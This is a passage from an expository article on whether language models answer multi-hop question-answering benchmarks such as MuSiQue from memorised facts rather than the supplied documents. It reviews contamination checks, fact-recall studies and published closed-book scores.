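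Researchers could search for the gold paragraphs instead. Xu and colleagues did something similar for SQuAD, searching for the passages rather than the questions, so their SQuAD figures are about source texts. They found 40.1% of the sampled passages dirty in DCLM-baseline but only 2.8% in the Pile, an older open corpus, even though the Pile includes English Wikipedia, the source of SQuAD's passages. The search accepts only exact matches, and the articles had probably changed since 2016 or were formatted differently. The rate also jumped from 2.7% to 33.0% between two web crawls from early 2025, perhaps because one of them included a verbatim copy of the passages. A low figure therefore doesn't rule out exposure, though a high one is good evidence of it. A search for the paragraph on Giles would also miss an obituary that gave his place of death in other words.

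### Testing the model's memory of a question

Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, so some methods use only the model's answers. One method hides part of a test item and asks the model to restore it. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did this with 513 MMLU questions and six models. They hid one of the wrong options, told the model which option was correct, and asked for the hidden text. Knowing the subject should be of limited help in guessing the exact wording of a wrong option, but the models reproduced it exactly 14.2% of the time on average. In a separate test, the researchers hid the longest word in the question, and the models restored it 47.4% of the time.

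When they also counted partial matches for the options, Reddy M and Karmakar flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorised, whereas a web search had flagged only 13.8%. The web search may well have missed some leaks, but 72.5% is probably much too high, because their baseline for the missing word is a random choice from the vocabulary and a language model can often fill a gap from context. Given "What ___ is used where Billy Giles died?", a model might well suggest "currency" without having seen the question. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate of partial matches but no exact matches on either task. Reddy M and Karmakar read this as an unusual form of memorisation, but a mismatch between the format of its answers and the scoring program seems at least as likely.

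MuSiQue questions are not multiple choice, so a tester cannot check for leaks by hiding a wrong option and asking the model to supply it. The tester could instead hide the name in "What currency is used where Giles died?", give the model the answer, "pound sterling", and ask for the missing name. Millions of people would fit, so a model that named Giles would almost certainly have seen the question. A model that had learned all about Giles from Wikipedia but had never seen the question would correctly fail this test, yet it could still answer the original question without documents.

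Another method is to reword the questions, which should lower a model's score if it relies on memorised wording but not if it knows the facts. Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions in two ways. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% when the wording changed, and to 54.5% when the main entities were described instead of named. The size of the drop is uncertain, because their breakdown by subject gives an average of 66.0% for the original questions rather than 61.5%. The version with descriptions may also be harder for a reason unrelated to memory, because a description can add a reasoning step. MuSiQue turns simple questions into multi-hop ones this way, for example by replacing "Belfast" with "where Billy Giles died".

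Rewording a benchmark can lower scores even when leaked questions have little effect on them. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (*WinoWhat*, 2025) paraphrased the validation set of WinoGrande, in which a model chooses between two ways to fill a gap in a sentence. Every model they tested did worse on the paraphrases, with Llama 2 70B falling from 78% to 70%. They then searched training data for benchmark sentences, and compared a test known to be in that data with one that probably was not. They found that memorisation had little effect on the WinoGrande scores. The paraphrased sentences may have been harder, or scores may have fallen because the paraphrases put the gap at the end of the sentence, which required a different scoring method.

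A stable score on reworded questions doesn't show whether a model needs the documents. A model that has learned where Giles died can answer "Which money do people use in the place of Billy Giles's death?" about as easily as the original wording. Perplexity comparisons can detect exposure to the passages, but a model may assign low perplexity to a passage and still be unable to state the fact that a question needs. To check whether it can, a tester has to ask the question without the documents.

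### Why developers can't just remove Wikipedia

Leaving Wikipedia out of the training data would not remove all of its text, because much of it also appears elsewhere on the web. DCLM-baseline is built from web pages rather than a Wikipedia download, yet it contained two fifths of the SQuAD passages that Xu and colleagues searched for. Developers could delete those copies too, but a model could still learn the same facts, such as that Belfast is in Northern Ireland, from news reports, reference sites and ordinary prose, and no filter will remove every such text.

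Removing benchmark text is a much smaller job but still error-prone. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a tool that searches training data for word sequences from the project's evaluation benchmarks and deletes the matches. The developers concentrated on midtraining, a later stage of training on selected data, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most near the end of training. The first version failed on SQuAD 2.0 because of a preprocessing problem and also handled DROP incorrectly. Such a tool is meant to remove copied test items, and it leaves the facts behind them in the training data.

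Most users are better served by a model that knows what is in Wikipedia, so few developers would remove those facts from their training data to keep a 2021 benchmark useful. Removing them also would not help with models they have already trained.

### Have the multi-hop datasets leaked?

MuSiQue and HotpotQA questions have had plenty of opportunity to leak. The official test sets are not public, so researchers often report results on the validation sets, whose answers anyone can download. *Explainable Multi-hop Question Generation* (2024) gives this reason for using the validation questions of both datasets as its test set. Xu and colleagues traced some leaks in other benchmarks to papers and blog posts that quoted a test question, and to new datasets derived from old ones. MuSiQue questions circulate in similar ways.

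There is little direct evidence that multi-hop test questions have ended up in pretraining data. Sainz and colleagues collected 566 reports on 91 datasets, and their lists of contaminated test and validation sets do not include MuSiQue, HotpotQA or 2WikiMultihopQA. The lists do include SQuAD 2.0 and Natural Questions, which are close to or among the sources of MuSiQue's single-hop questions. But the database covers only what volunteers chose to check up to mid-2024, so the absence of the multi-hop datasets is weak evidence that they have not leaked. Xu and colleagues did not include any of the three in their 24 benchmarks.

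*Compositional Self-Improvement* is one clear case of a training split in use. It trained three Qwen3.5 models on MuSiQue, starting with single-hop questions and their reference answers. The models then went through three rounds on questions of two, three and four hops, learning from answers they had built up step by step. Accuracy on four-hop validation questions rose during the first two rounds, before the models had trained on any four-hop questions. Since the models had the passages at test time, this suggests that they got better at the task and did not just pick up the answers.

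That is a legitimate use of a training split, and the researchers disclosed it. When a developer does not publish its training data, outsiders cannot tell whether a higher MuSiQue score comes from practice on MuSiQue or from a more general improvement. But any large general-purpose model has almost certainly been trained on Wikipedia. Learned source texts are therefore a likelier explanation than leaked questions for most of what such models can answer closed-book, although the published evidence does not rule out leaks.

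## How facts learned in training become multi-hop answers

To answer the Giles question from training alone, a model has to recall the three facts behind it and then combine them. A model may have been trained on text about Giles's death but fail to recall where it happened, or it may recall each of the three facts when asked separately but still get the full question wrong. Closed-book scores rise when models get better at recalling facts, combining them, or both.

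### Recalling a single fact

Models are much better at recalling facts that appear often in their training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mention both a TriviaQA question's main entity and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. The open model BLOOM-176B got about 25% of questions right when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

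Questions about rare facts might be inherently harder, so the researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that the documents themselves had improved accuracy. The first fact in the Giles question is therefore probably the hardest to recall, because few web pages mention where Giles died, while many mention Belfast and Northern Ireland together.

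The number of forms in which a fact appears also matters. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) taught small models about invented people using five versions of each biography, with the details in different orders. Earlier work had shown that models need this variety to reliably answer questions about what they have read.

Larger models recall more facts. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on six simple relations, such as a country's capital or an athlete's sport. In the Pythia family, accuracy rose from 13% at 160 million parameters to 53% at 12 billion. Models with 1.4 billion parameters or more got at least 85% of capitals and official languages right. Currencies are probably about as easy to recall, so even fairly small models could have answered the last step of the Giles question.

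Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad to obscure, and checked the references against online databases. The accuracy of the references roughly followed

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of published works on the topic, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. The formula explained 60% of the variation across 16 models. Scholarly references are not Wikipedia facts, and S describes a whole topic rather than a single fact, but the S shape probably carries over. It means that recall improves slowly when it is close to 0 or 1 and fastest when it is around one half. In three of the four model families, a tenfold increase in size raised quality by 0.22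 to 0.24.

A model can also store a fact and fail to produce it when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and asked it to fill in what came next. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked about it without the passage, in two wordings and in both directions. For example, they might ask where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them when answering without reasoning first.

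The difficulty with rare facts was mostly in recalling them, not storing them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of these stored facts, it recalled 84.6% from the most visited pages and 63.3% from the least visited. Kandpal and colleagues had estimated that models would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. That now looks far too pessimistic, although the two papers define rare facts differently. Because many stored facts are not recalled, a model's closed-book score can rise without the model learning anything new, if it gets better at recalling what it has stored.

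### Combining facts in a single pass

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one pass through the model's layers. If the model has to answer the Giles question immediately, it must get from Giles to the pound in a single pass, without writing down Belfast or Northern Ireland. If it can write out its reasoning first (called chain-of-thought), it can write "Giles died in Belfast" and use that sentence as input for the next step.

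In 2023, Press and colleagues drew attention to the difficulty of the first case, using the term "compositionality gap" for models' failure to answer a two-hop question even when they can answer both of its single-hop questions. Karmim and colleagues recount that the gap persisted in models with up to 175 billion parameters, so making models larger did not seem to close it.

Karmim and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data. They invented 100,000 people, each with a friend, an enemy and six attributes, such as a birthday and a birth city. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of these people. For one group, the training text also contained two-hop facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. The second group appeared only in ordinary biographies. They then trained the models to answer questions about three quarters of the first group, and tested the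 models on the rest of that group and on the second group.

Models trained without any two-hop text answered 97% of single-hop questions about the second group but only about 1% of two-hop questions. The best mixture of two-hop text raised two-hop accuracy to 76% for the people in the first group who were kept for testing. For the second group it stayed at about 1%, even though the models still answered 82% of single-hop questions about them. Three-hop accuracy remained at 1–2% for both groups. The models seem to have learned to combine facts about particular people without learning a general method they could apply to others.

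Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer model on artificial symbols. The model could combine a new pair of facts if the second fact had already served as the second step of some training question. If it had seen that fact only on its own, it failed, however long they trained it. In their explanation, the lower layers work out the bridge entity, and the upper layers then have to look up a fact about it. But when the model learns a fact on its own, the lower layers can do the whole lookup, so the upper layers learn only to pass on the result. When the researchers changed the model to run the same layers twice, it could combine the facts it had previously failed to combine.

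Both experiments used tiny models and artificial data, but larger models show something similar with newly taught facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including GPT-4o, on facts about fictional couples and their birthplaces. The models could state each fact and could combine the facts when they wrote out their reasoning, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. They succeeded more often if the two facts had appeared in the same training document, or if one of the facts was real and had been learned in pretraining.

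Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested how well three models with seven or eight billion parameters combine old and new facts. The models could combine two facts they had already learned in just over half of the cases. When Shi taught them a new first fact, such as a person's change of citizenship, and asked for the head of state of that person's country, they succeeded only about 30% of the time. Shi traced the difference to the middle layers, where the second step begins. These layers still represented the old country, even though the models could give the new one as an answer.

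Most of MuSiQue is closer to the favourable cases in these experiments, because models learn Wikipedia facts in pretraining, often from documents that mention several of them together. An article about Giles, for example, could easily mention both Belfast and Northern Ireland. Karmim and colleagues do not establish whether this overlap can replace the explicit two-hop text in their experiment, but Balesni and colleagues' results suggest that it can at least help.

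Newer models are also much better at combining facts in one pass. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tests whether models can combine well-known but unrelated facts without writing any reasoning. One question, for example, asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. Greenblatt could not fully switch off Gemini's reasoning and counted any answer that came with visible reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that Gemini's figures are too high, because the service used to access it may sometimes have failed to return its reasoning.

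A three-hop question needs two combinations, so a success rate of 60% per combination would give scores of 60% on two-hop questions, 36% on three-hop and 22% on four-hop. Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop and three-hop scores fit this well, but every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. There still seems to be a limit to how many steps a model can take in a single pass.

### Combining facts in writing

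The experiments on single-pass answers do not reliably predict how models perform when they can reason before answering. Once a model has written down a bridge entity, it no longer has to work out the next step from an internal representation. The models that Balesni and colleagues trained could combine their new facts when they wrote out the intermediate step, but could not do so at all when they answered directly.

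*Composition Collapse* (2026) first checks that a model gives a fact consistently across different wordings and can answer each part of a question on its own. These checks matter because a model can get a single-hop question right once by luck, and a simple measure of the compositionality gap would then count a failure of recall as a failure to combine facts. Some models pass both checks and still fail the full question. Chain-of-thought reasoning reduced these failures by a factor of three to five but did not eliminate them.

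More surprisingly, reasoning also helps models recall individual facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models with reasoning on and off, mostly on questions that need only one fact, and reasoning improved the results throughout. Part of the benefit came from the extra computation alone. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think" repeated over and over, its accuracy on one set of questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning.

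The content of the reasoning mattered more. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the related facts that the model had mentioned, removed statements that gave away the answer, and returned the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain from reasoning. However, the model was more likely to answer incorrectly when it had made up facts along the way. In a multi-hop question, a made-up bridge entity will often make every later step wrong.

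In Calderon and colleagues' tests, frontier models failed to recall 26–34% of facts without reasoning and 11–12% with it. When reasoning raises a closed-book MuSiQue score, part of the gain may therefore come from better recall rather than better multi-hop reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues found no evidence that reasoning helped more on questions marked as complex than on simple ones, though they had few complex questions.

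### A calculation of the drift

A small improvement in recall can have a large effect on a multi-hop score. Suppose a language model recalls each fact with probability m, independently of the others, and answers correctly exactly when it recalls all the facts a question requires. It then answers a k-hop question correctly with probability m^k. Trivedi and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to reading steps from documents.

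According to *Compositional Self-Improvement*, MuSiQue's answerable validation questions consist of 1,252 with two hops, 760 with three and 405 with four. The expected score on all 2,417 is

score = (1,252m² + 760m³ + 405m⁴) / 2,417

| Recall per fact (m) | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 9% | 3% | 1% | 6% |
| 0.44 | 19% | 9% | 4% | 13% |
| 0.58 | 34% | 20% | 11% | 25% |
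| 0.75 | 56% | 42% | 32% | 48% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 73% | 66% | 76% |

*Hi-Q* (2026), a paper on multi-hop retrieval, reports closed-book exact match scores of 13.1 for GPT-4o-mini and 25.0 for GPT-5, which correspond to the rows for 0.44 and 0.58. Between these rows, recall per fact rises by about a third and the score nearly doubles. A model that can recall 30% of the facts may still score only 6%, so a dataset can seem to depend on its documents even when models can already recall much of their content. If Wikipedia facts followed the slope that Smith and colleagues found for references, raising recall from 0.44 to 0.58 would take a model about four times as large.

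The calculation's match with these two scores is not evidence for it, since some value of m will fit any score. A separate estimate of m gives a better test. Calderon and colleagues report direct recall rates of 66–74% for frontier models, which would imply a MuSiQue score of 35–46%, and rates of 88–89% with reasoning, which would imply more than 70%. GPT-5's score of 25.0 is well below both. Exact match lowers scores by rejecting some correct answers. MuSiQue's designers also removed many first-step questions that models could answer without a paragraph, so the remaining facts are probably harder than average. Some of the shortfall may also come from failures to combine facts.

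To allow for those failures, suppose that each combination succeeds with probability c. A k-hop question needs k − 1 combinations, so its chance of success is m^k × c^(k−1). With m fixed at 0.58, increasing c from 0.6 to 1 raises the expected score from 13% to 25%. This is the same rise as before, but the model recalls no more facts. The overall closed-book score therefore can't show whether a model has recalled more facts or combined them more reliably.

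The assumption of independence is also wrong, since a model that knows one fact about a famous person probably knows others. Suppose recall is 0.8 for the facts in half of the questions and 0.2 for those in the other half. Average recall is 0.5, which would give a score of 18% on MuSiQue if recall were the same for every question. With the uneven split, the expected score is 29%, because the model gets most of the two-hop questions about well-known subjects right. The effect is strongest on long questions, with four-hop accuracy rising from 6% to 21%. Facts about people and places with Wikipedia articles are also easier to recall than facts in general, so a model may do better on MuSiQue than we would predict from its recall of obscure facts.

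A model can also reach the right answer by accident, as when it confuses Giles's place of death with his birthplace. If such guesses succeed 5% of the time when the proper chain fails, then at m = 0.44 they raise two-hop accuracy from 19% to 23% and four-hop accuracy from 4% to 9%. Guessing therefore accounts for a larger share of the correct answers on long questions than on short ones.

### Accuracy by number of hops

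Closed-book accuracy should fall by a roughly constant factor with each added hop if models answer by recalling and combining facts, but stay about the same if they mostly guess from the last part of the question. A fall would not prove that a model is working from memory, because accuracy also falls with added hops when models have documents. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, given retrieved documents, correctly answered 57.7% of two-hop, 44.0% of three-hop and 31.9% of four-hop MuSiQue questions.

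The closest closed-book data come from MQuAKE, which, like MuSiQue, has questions of up to four hops. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked two fairly small open models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, the multi-hop questions and the single-hop questions behind them. These percentages are calculated from their counts.

| Model | Hops | Knew all the facts | Answered correctly when it knew them | Both |
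|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 2 | 49% | 44% | 21% |
| GPT-J-6B | 3 | 45% | 27% | 12% |
| GPT-J-6B | 4 | 32% | 19% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 77% | 59% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 64% | 41% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 80% | 41% | 33% |

GPT-J's overall results fell by about half with each hop, as the simple calculation predicts for m just under 0.5, but for different reasons. GPT-J recalled all the facts for 49% of two-hop questions. If it recalled each fact independently, that share would be 34% for three-hop questions and 24% for four-hop questions. The actual shares were 45% and 32%, so recall of facts within the same question was probably correlated. More of the drop came from failures to combine facts that it recalled.

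Contrary to the expected pattern, Llama 3 did better on four-hop questions than on three-hop ones, mainly because it knew the facts behind the four-hop questions more often. In MQuAKE, questions with different numbers of hops therefore seem to rely on facts of different difficulty. The same could be true of MuSiQue, where an uneven fall in accuracy as hops increase might be due more to the choice of facts than to the models.

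Liu and colleagues' categories leave out questions that a model answered correctly despite failing one of the steps, so the table cannot show how often guesses and shortcuts worked. But their analysis of the models' internal states suggests that the models did not always work through the steps in order. On four-hop questions, the researchers could often detect the final answer in an earlier layer of Llama 3 than the first bridge entity.

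MuSiQue includes the individual steps of each question, so researchers could run the same test on current models, with reasoning switched on and off. They would need to ask each full question and each of its steps closed-book, and also count the full questions a model answers correctly despite failing a step. If a model combines recalled facts, it should be able to answer the steps of most questions it gets right, whether they have two hops or four.

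## How many questions models answer with the documents removed

Trivedi and colleagues' question-only model scored an F1 of 4.6 on MuSiQue. Researchers have since measured closed-book F1 scores of 37.6 for GPT-5, released in 2025, and 45.6 for GLM-5.1, a 2026 model from Z.ai. Models clearly answer more of MuSiQue without documents than they used to, but it is hard to say how much more because the scores come from papers with different questions, prompts and scoring rules. These differences can move a score by ten points.

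### The published scores

Most closed-book scores come from retrieval research. Researchers who propose a new retrieval method usually also test the answering model without documents, as a baseline.

An early example is *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (2022), by the team that built MuSiQue. They gave GPT-3 multi-hop questions without documents and had it write out its reasoning. One MuSiQue question asks for the castle in the city where the performer of *A Collection 1984–1989* was born. The performer is Jane Siberry, who was born in Toronto, so the answer is Casa Loma. GPT-3 named the band The The, gave London as its birthplace and answered "Tower of London". They found that GPT-3 often got the first fact wrong, which made the later steps wrong too.

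On MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, GPT-3 did much worse closed-book than with the team's retrieval method. The team also tested GPT-3 on IIRC, a dataset of questions about passages that leave out some of the facts needed to answer them. GPT-3 did about as well on IIRC without a retriever, and the researchers suggested that the model might already contain the relevant facts. So by 2022, better retrieval already did not improve a large model's answers on at least one dataset.

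In *MemGraphRAG*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo on 1,000 questions each from MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. It scored 10.1% on MuSiQue, 32.7% on HotpotQA and 28.3% on 2WikiMultihopQA when an answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers instead, the MuSiQue score rose to 21.4%. GPT-4o-mini, a newer model, did better than GPT-3.5-Turbo on MuSiQue by the first measure, with 14.1%, but worse by the second, with 15.2%.

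Several other papers use the same questions. *From RAG to Memory* (2025) used 1,000 random questions from each dataset to test GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. *Hi-Q* reused these sets for its closed-book control, in which GPT-4o-mini received only the question, and repeated the MuSiQue part with GPT-5. Li, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.3 70B on the same sets again, along with Qwen2.5-72B, in *Retrieving Complementary Evidence for Multi-Hop RAG with Semantic Gain Graphs*.

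The shared MuSiQue set seems to have the same mix of two-, three- and four-hop questions as the full validation set. *Hi-Q* reports its retrieval system's F1 for each number of hops. Weighting these scores by the proportions in the full set gives 57.2, the same as the overall F1 that *Hi-Q* reports for the 1,000 questions.

GLM-5.1's scores come from *Retrieval as Reasoning* (Ming, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used the first 500 questions of each dataset in their original order. Each table cell gives exact match and then F1, and the year is the model's release year.

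| Model | Year | Source | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only model | 2021 | Trivedi and colleagues | – / 4.6 | – / 19.6 | – / 27.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | *From RAG to Memory* | 11.2 / 22.0 | 28.6 / 41.0 | 30.2 / 36.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | *Hi-Q* | 13.1 / 21.7 | 29.4 / 39.7 | 23.1 / 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2024 | Li and colleagues | 5.1 / 13.6 | 25.6 / 34.6 | 26.5 / 30.8 |
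| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | Li and colleagues | 6.9 / 16.7 | 29.7 / 40.6 | 29.2 / 35.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | *From RAG to Memory* | 17.6 / 26.1 | 37.0 / 47.3 | 36.5 / 42.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | *Hi-Q* | 25.0 / 37.6 | – | – |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | Ming and colleagues | 37.2 / 45.6 | 44.2 / 55.1 | 54.6 / 63.8 |

### Which scores can be compared

Llama 3.3 70B appears twice in the table, with exact match scores of 17.6 in one paper and 6.9 in another on the same MuSiQue questions. That 10.7-point difference is nearly as large as the one between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 in *Hi-Q*. The most likely cause is the prompt. Letting the model reason before answering, or showing it an example of a short answer, should raise exact match. But F1 also differs by more than nine points, so answer format is probably not the only cause. GPT-4o-mini's two MuSiQue scores are much closer, though its exact match on 2WikiMultihopQA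 also differs by seven points between papers.

It is therefore much safer to compare models within a paper than across papers. Llama 3.3 70B beats GPT-4o-mini on all three datasets in *From RAG to Memory* and Qwen2.5-72B on all three in Li and colleagues' paper. These models all came out in the second half of 2024, so the comparisons show that models of about the same age can differ, but they provide little information about change over time.

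The best evidence that newer models answer more questions without the documents comes from *Hi-Q*. It tested two models released about a year apart on the same 1,000 questions with the documents removed, and exact match rose from 13.1 for the older model to 25.0 for GPT-5. With this many questions, chance would typically move either score by no more than two or three points, so it doesn't explain the increase.

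GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4o-mini, but it was also OpenAI's flagship and can reason at length before it answers, whereas GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even in 2024. The scores don't show whether GPT-5 knew more of the facts, combined them better or had seen the same or similar questions in training.

*Hi-Q* reports that when GPT-5 rewrote the search queries, it often supplied bridge entities that the retriever had never found. The paper therefore keeps GPT-4o-mini as the reader in its main experiments, so that differences in the scores reflect the retrieval methods.

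GPT-5 still failed three quarters of the questions by exact match, and GLM-5.1 failed 63% of its set. Some of these failures will be correct answers in different words. Different models may also fail on different questions. On the shared set, GPT-5 got 25.0% right, Llama 3.3 70B at most 17.6% and GPT-4o-mini at most 13.1%. Together, the three models answered 25% of the set correctly if the weaker two got right only questions that GPT-5 also got right, and up to 56% if no two models got the same question right. The actual share is probably closer to 25%, since models tend to know the same well-known facts, but checking this would require each model's answers to each question.

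### Does GLM-5.1 know more than GPT-5?

GLM-5.1 scored an exact match of 37.2, compared with GPT-5's 25.0, but its questions may have been easier. Just over half of MuSiQue's validation questions have two hops, so a random sample of 500 would include about 260 of them. *Probabilistic Tree-of-thought Reasoning for Answering Knowledge-intensive Complex Questions* (2023), for example, uses test sets of 500 validation questions that MuSiQue's builders drew at random. Ming and colleagues instead took the first 500 in the file. If the file lists two-hop questions first, all 500 would have two hops.

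Some indirect evidence supports this. Ming and colleagues argue that their retrieval method helps most on questions with many hops, and they support this with 2WikiMultihopQA scores broken down by number of hops. They give no such breakdown for MuSiQue, which seems a more natural place to look because it has a wider range of hops. The omission would make sense if their MuSiQue questions all had two hops, but they may have just left the breakdown out.

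The difference could be large enough to explain most of GLM-5.1's lead. Under the simple model of recall from the previous section, a model that scores 25% on the full mix would score about 34% on two-hop questions alone. GLM-5.1's score of 37.2 is only slightly higher, and with 500 questions, chance could shift the score by about four points either way. If the 500 questions have the usual mix, GLM-5.1 probably did answer more from memory than GPT-5, though the prompts may also have differed.

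Ming and colleagues also do not say which split they used. The questions presumably came from the validation or training set, whose answers are public. If they came from the training set, GLM-5.1's developers could legitimately have trained on them.

GLM-5.1 took 30.0 seconds per MuSiQue question without documents, compared with 26.9 seconds when an ordinary retriever supplied five passages. Ming and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra text that the model generates when it has to rely on its own knowledge. Its score therefore seems to depend on more than simple recall, though a user who saw only the short final answers might not realize this.

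Stronger models have come out since GPT-5 and GLM-5.1, so these scores probably understate how much of MuSiQue current models can answer closed-book.

### GPT-4o's score of 27%

In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested models for knowledge leakage using questions from LongBench, a collection of long-document tests that includes parts of all three multi-hop datasets. In the closed-book test, they removed the documents. In two other tests, they kept the documents and changed the question, reversing its meaning in one and rewording it in the other.

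The three closed-book columns in the table show the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. "Reversed" shows the percentage of HotpotQA questions with changed meanings to which the model gave the original answer. The last two columns show how many percentage points its score changed when the questions were reworded.

| Model | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | Reversed | Reworded HotpotQA | Reworded 2Wiki |
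|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9 | 26 | 24 | 29 | −7 | +3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10 | 27 | 28 | 37 | −3 | +4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 28 | 27 | 19 | −7 | −33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12 | 26 | 28 | 21 | −12 | −25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 | 37 | 30 | – | −6 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 41 | 35 | 18 | −12 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14 | 37 | 23 | 40 | +3 | +10 |
| Phi-4 | 12 | 27 | 35 | 34 | +5 | +17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17 | 39 | 33 | 13 | −9 | −5 |

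GPT-4o's 27% on MuSiQue is higher than the 25.0 that *Hi-Q* reports for GPT-5, a newer and stronger model, but this is very unlikely to mean that GPT-4o knows more. LongBench's subsets usually have only 200 questions, so chance alone could move a score of 27% by about six points in either direction. The questions also differ from those in *Hi-Q*, and the prompts may too.

The scoring was probably looser as well. Fang and colleagues call their measure exact match, but it can't be exact match in the usual sense. An answer that exactly matches the reference also has an F1 of 1, so average exact match can't exceed average F1. For GPT-4o on MuSiQue with documents, they report an exact match of 0.51 and an F1 of 0.48. For Phi-4 on 2WikiMultihopQA, the figures are 0.63 and 0.23. A rule that accepts any answer containing the reference would produce this pattern, because a long answer can contain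 the right words and still have a low F1.

Accepting any answer that contains the reference may add only a few points on MuSiQue. Wu and colleagues, who scored answers this way, got 14.1% for GPT-4o-mini, compared with exact match scores of 11.2% and 13.1% in the other two papers. The difference is larger on HotpotQA, at 38.1% against about 29%. The looser scoring therefore probably explains only part of GPT-4o's result, and the small sample could easily explain the rest.

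The closed-book scores within *LastingBench* are easier to compare, and newer models don't always score higher. Qwen3-8B came out after Qwen2.5-7B but scored two points lower on MuSiQue. Llama 4 Maverick is about a year newer than GPT-4o but scored half as high. Two of the top three models on MuSiQue, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, are large general-purpose models from 2024. Small differences mean little with so few questions, but the scores suggest that a small new model can still depend on MuSiQue's documents about as much as its predecessor did.

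### Why MuSiQue has held up better

Every model in both tables scored lower on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. Fang and colleagues suggest that this is because the other two datasets came out earlier, so their questions have had more time to get into training data, and because MuSiQue's construction ties each question more tightly to its documents.

The release dates are not a convincing explanation. 2WikiMultihopQA appeared only about a year before MuSiQue, and both had been public for some time when developers collected training data for the models in *LastingBench*. MuSiQue also had the lowest question-only score in Trivedi and colleagues' tests, before there was much time for leaks. If models mainly answer from facts they learned from Wikipedia, the questions' release dates should hardly matter, because the articles behind all three datasets are older than the questions.

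How a benchmark is constructed matters more, and much of the difference seems to come from MuSiQue's lack of comparison questions. When a question asks which of two films has the older director, a model with no information about the directors will still be right about half the time.

Ming and colleagues break down GLM-5.1's closed-book F1 on 2WikiMultihopQA by question type. The model scored 81.5 on comparison questions, 68.9 on questions that compare two entities through a linked entity for each, and 64.3 on questions that require working out a family relation, such as who someone's grandfather was. It scored 52.3 on compositional questions, which follow a chain from one fact to the next and most resemble MuSiQue's.

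GLM-5.1's overall F1 was 63.8 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 45.6 on MuSiQue, a gap of about 18 points. The gap falls to about 7 points when only 2WikiMultihopQA's compositional questions are counted. MuSiQue's filter may account for some of those 7 points, but the samples are small, so some could be chance. If the MuSiQue questions given to GLM-5.1 all had two hops, the gap would be larger on the benchmark's normal mix of hop counts.

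The breakdown also shows that the number of gold documents poorly predicts how well a model can answer a question from memory. Questions that compare two entities through other entities linked to them need four gold documents, yet GLM-5.1 did much better on them than on compositional questions, most of which need two.

MuSiQue's advantage over HotpotQA has also shrunk in relative terms. The question-only model's F1 was more than four times as high on HotpotQA as on MuSiQue. The ratio was 1.8 for GPT-4o-mini in *Hi-Q* and only 1.2 for GLM-5.1, although the possible excess of two-hop questions makes the last figure uncertain. The filter and the lack of answer options protect much less against a model that has learned the facts.

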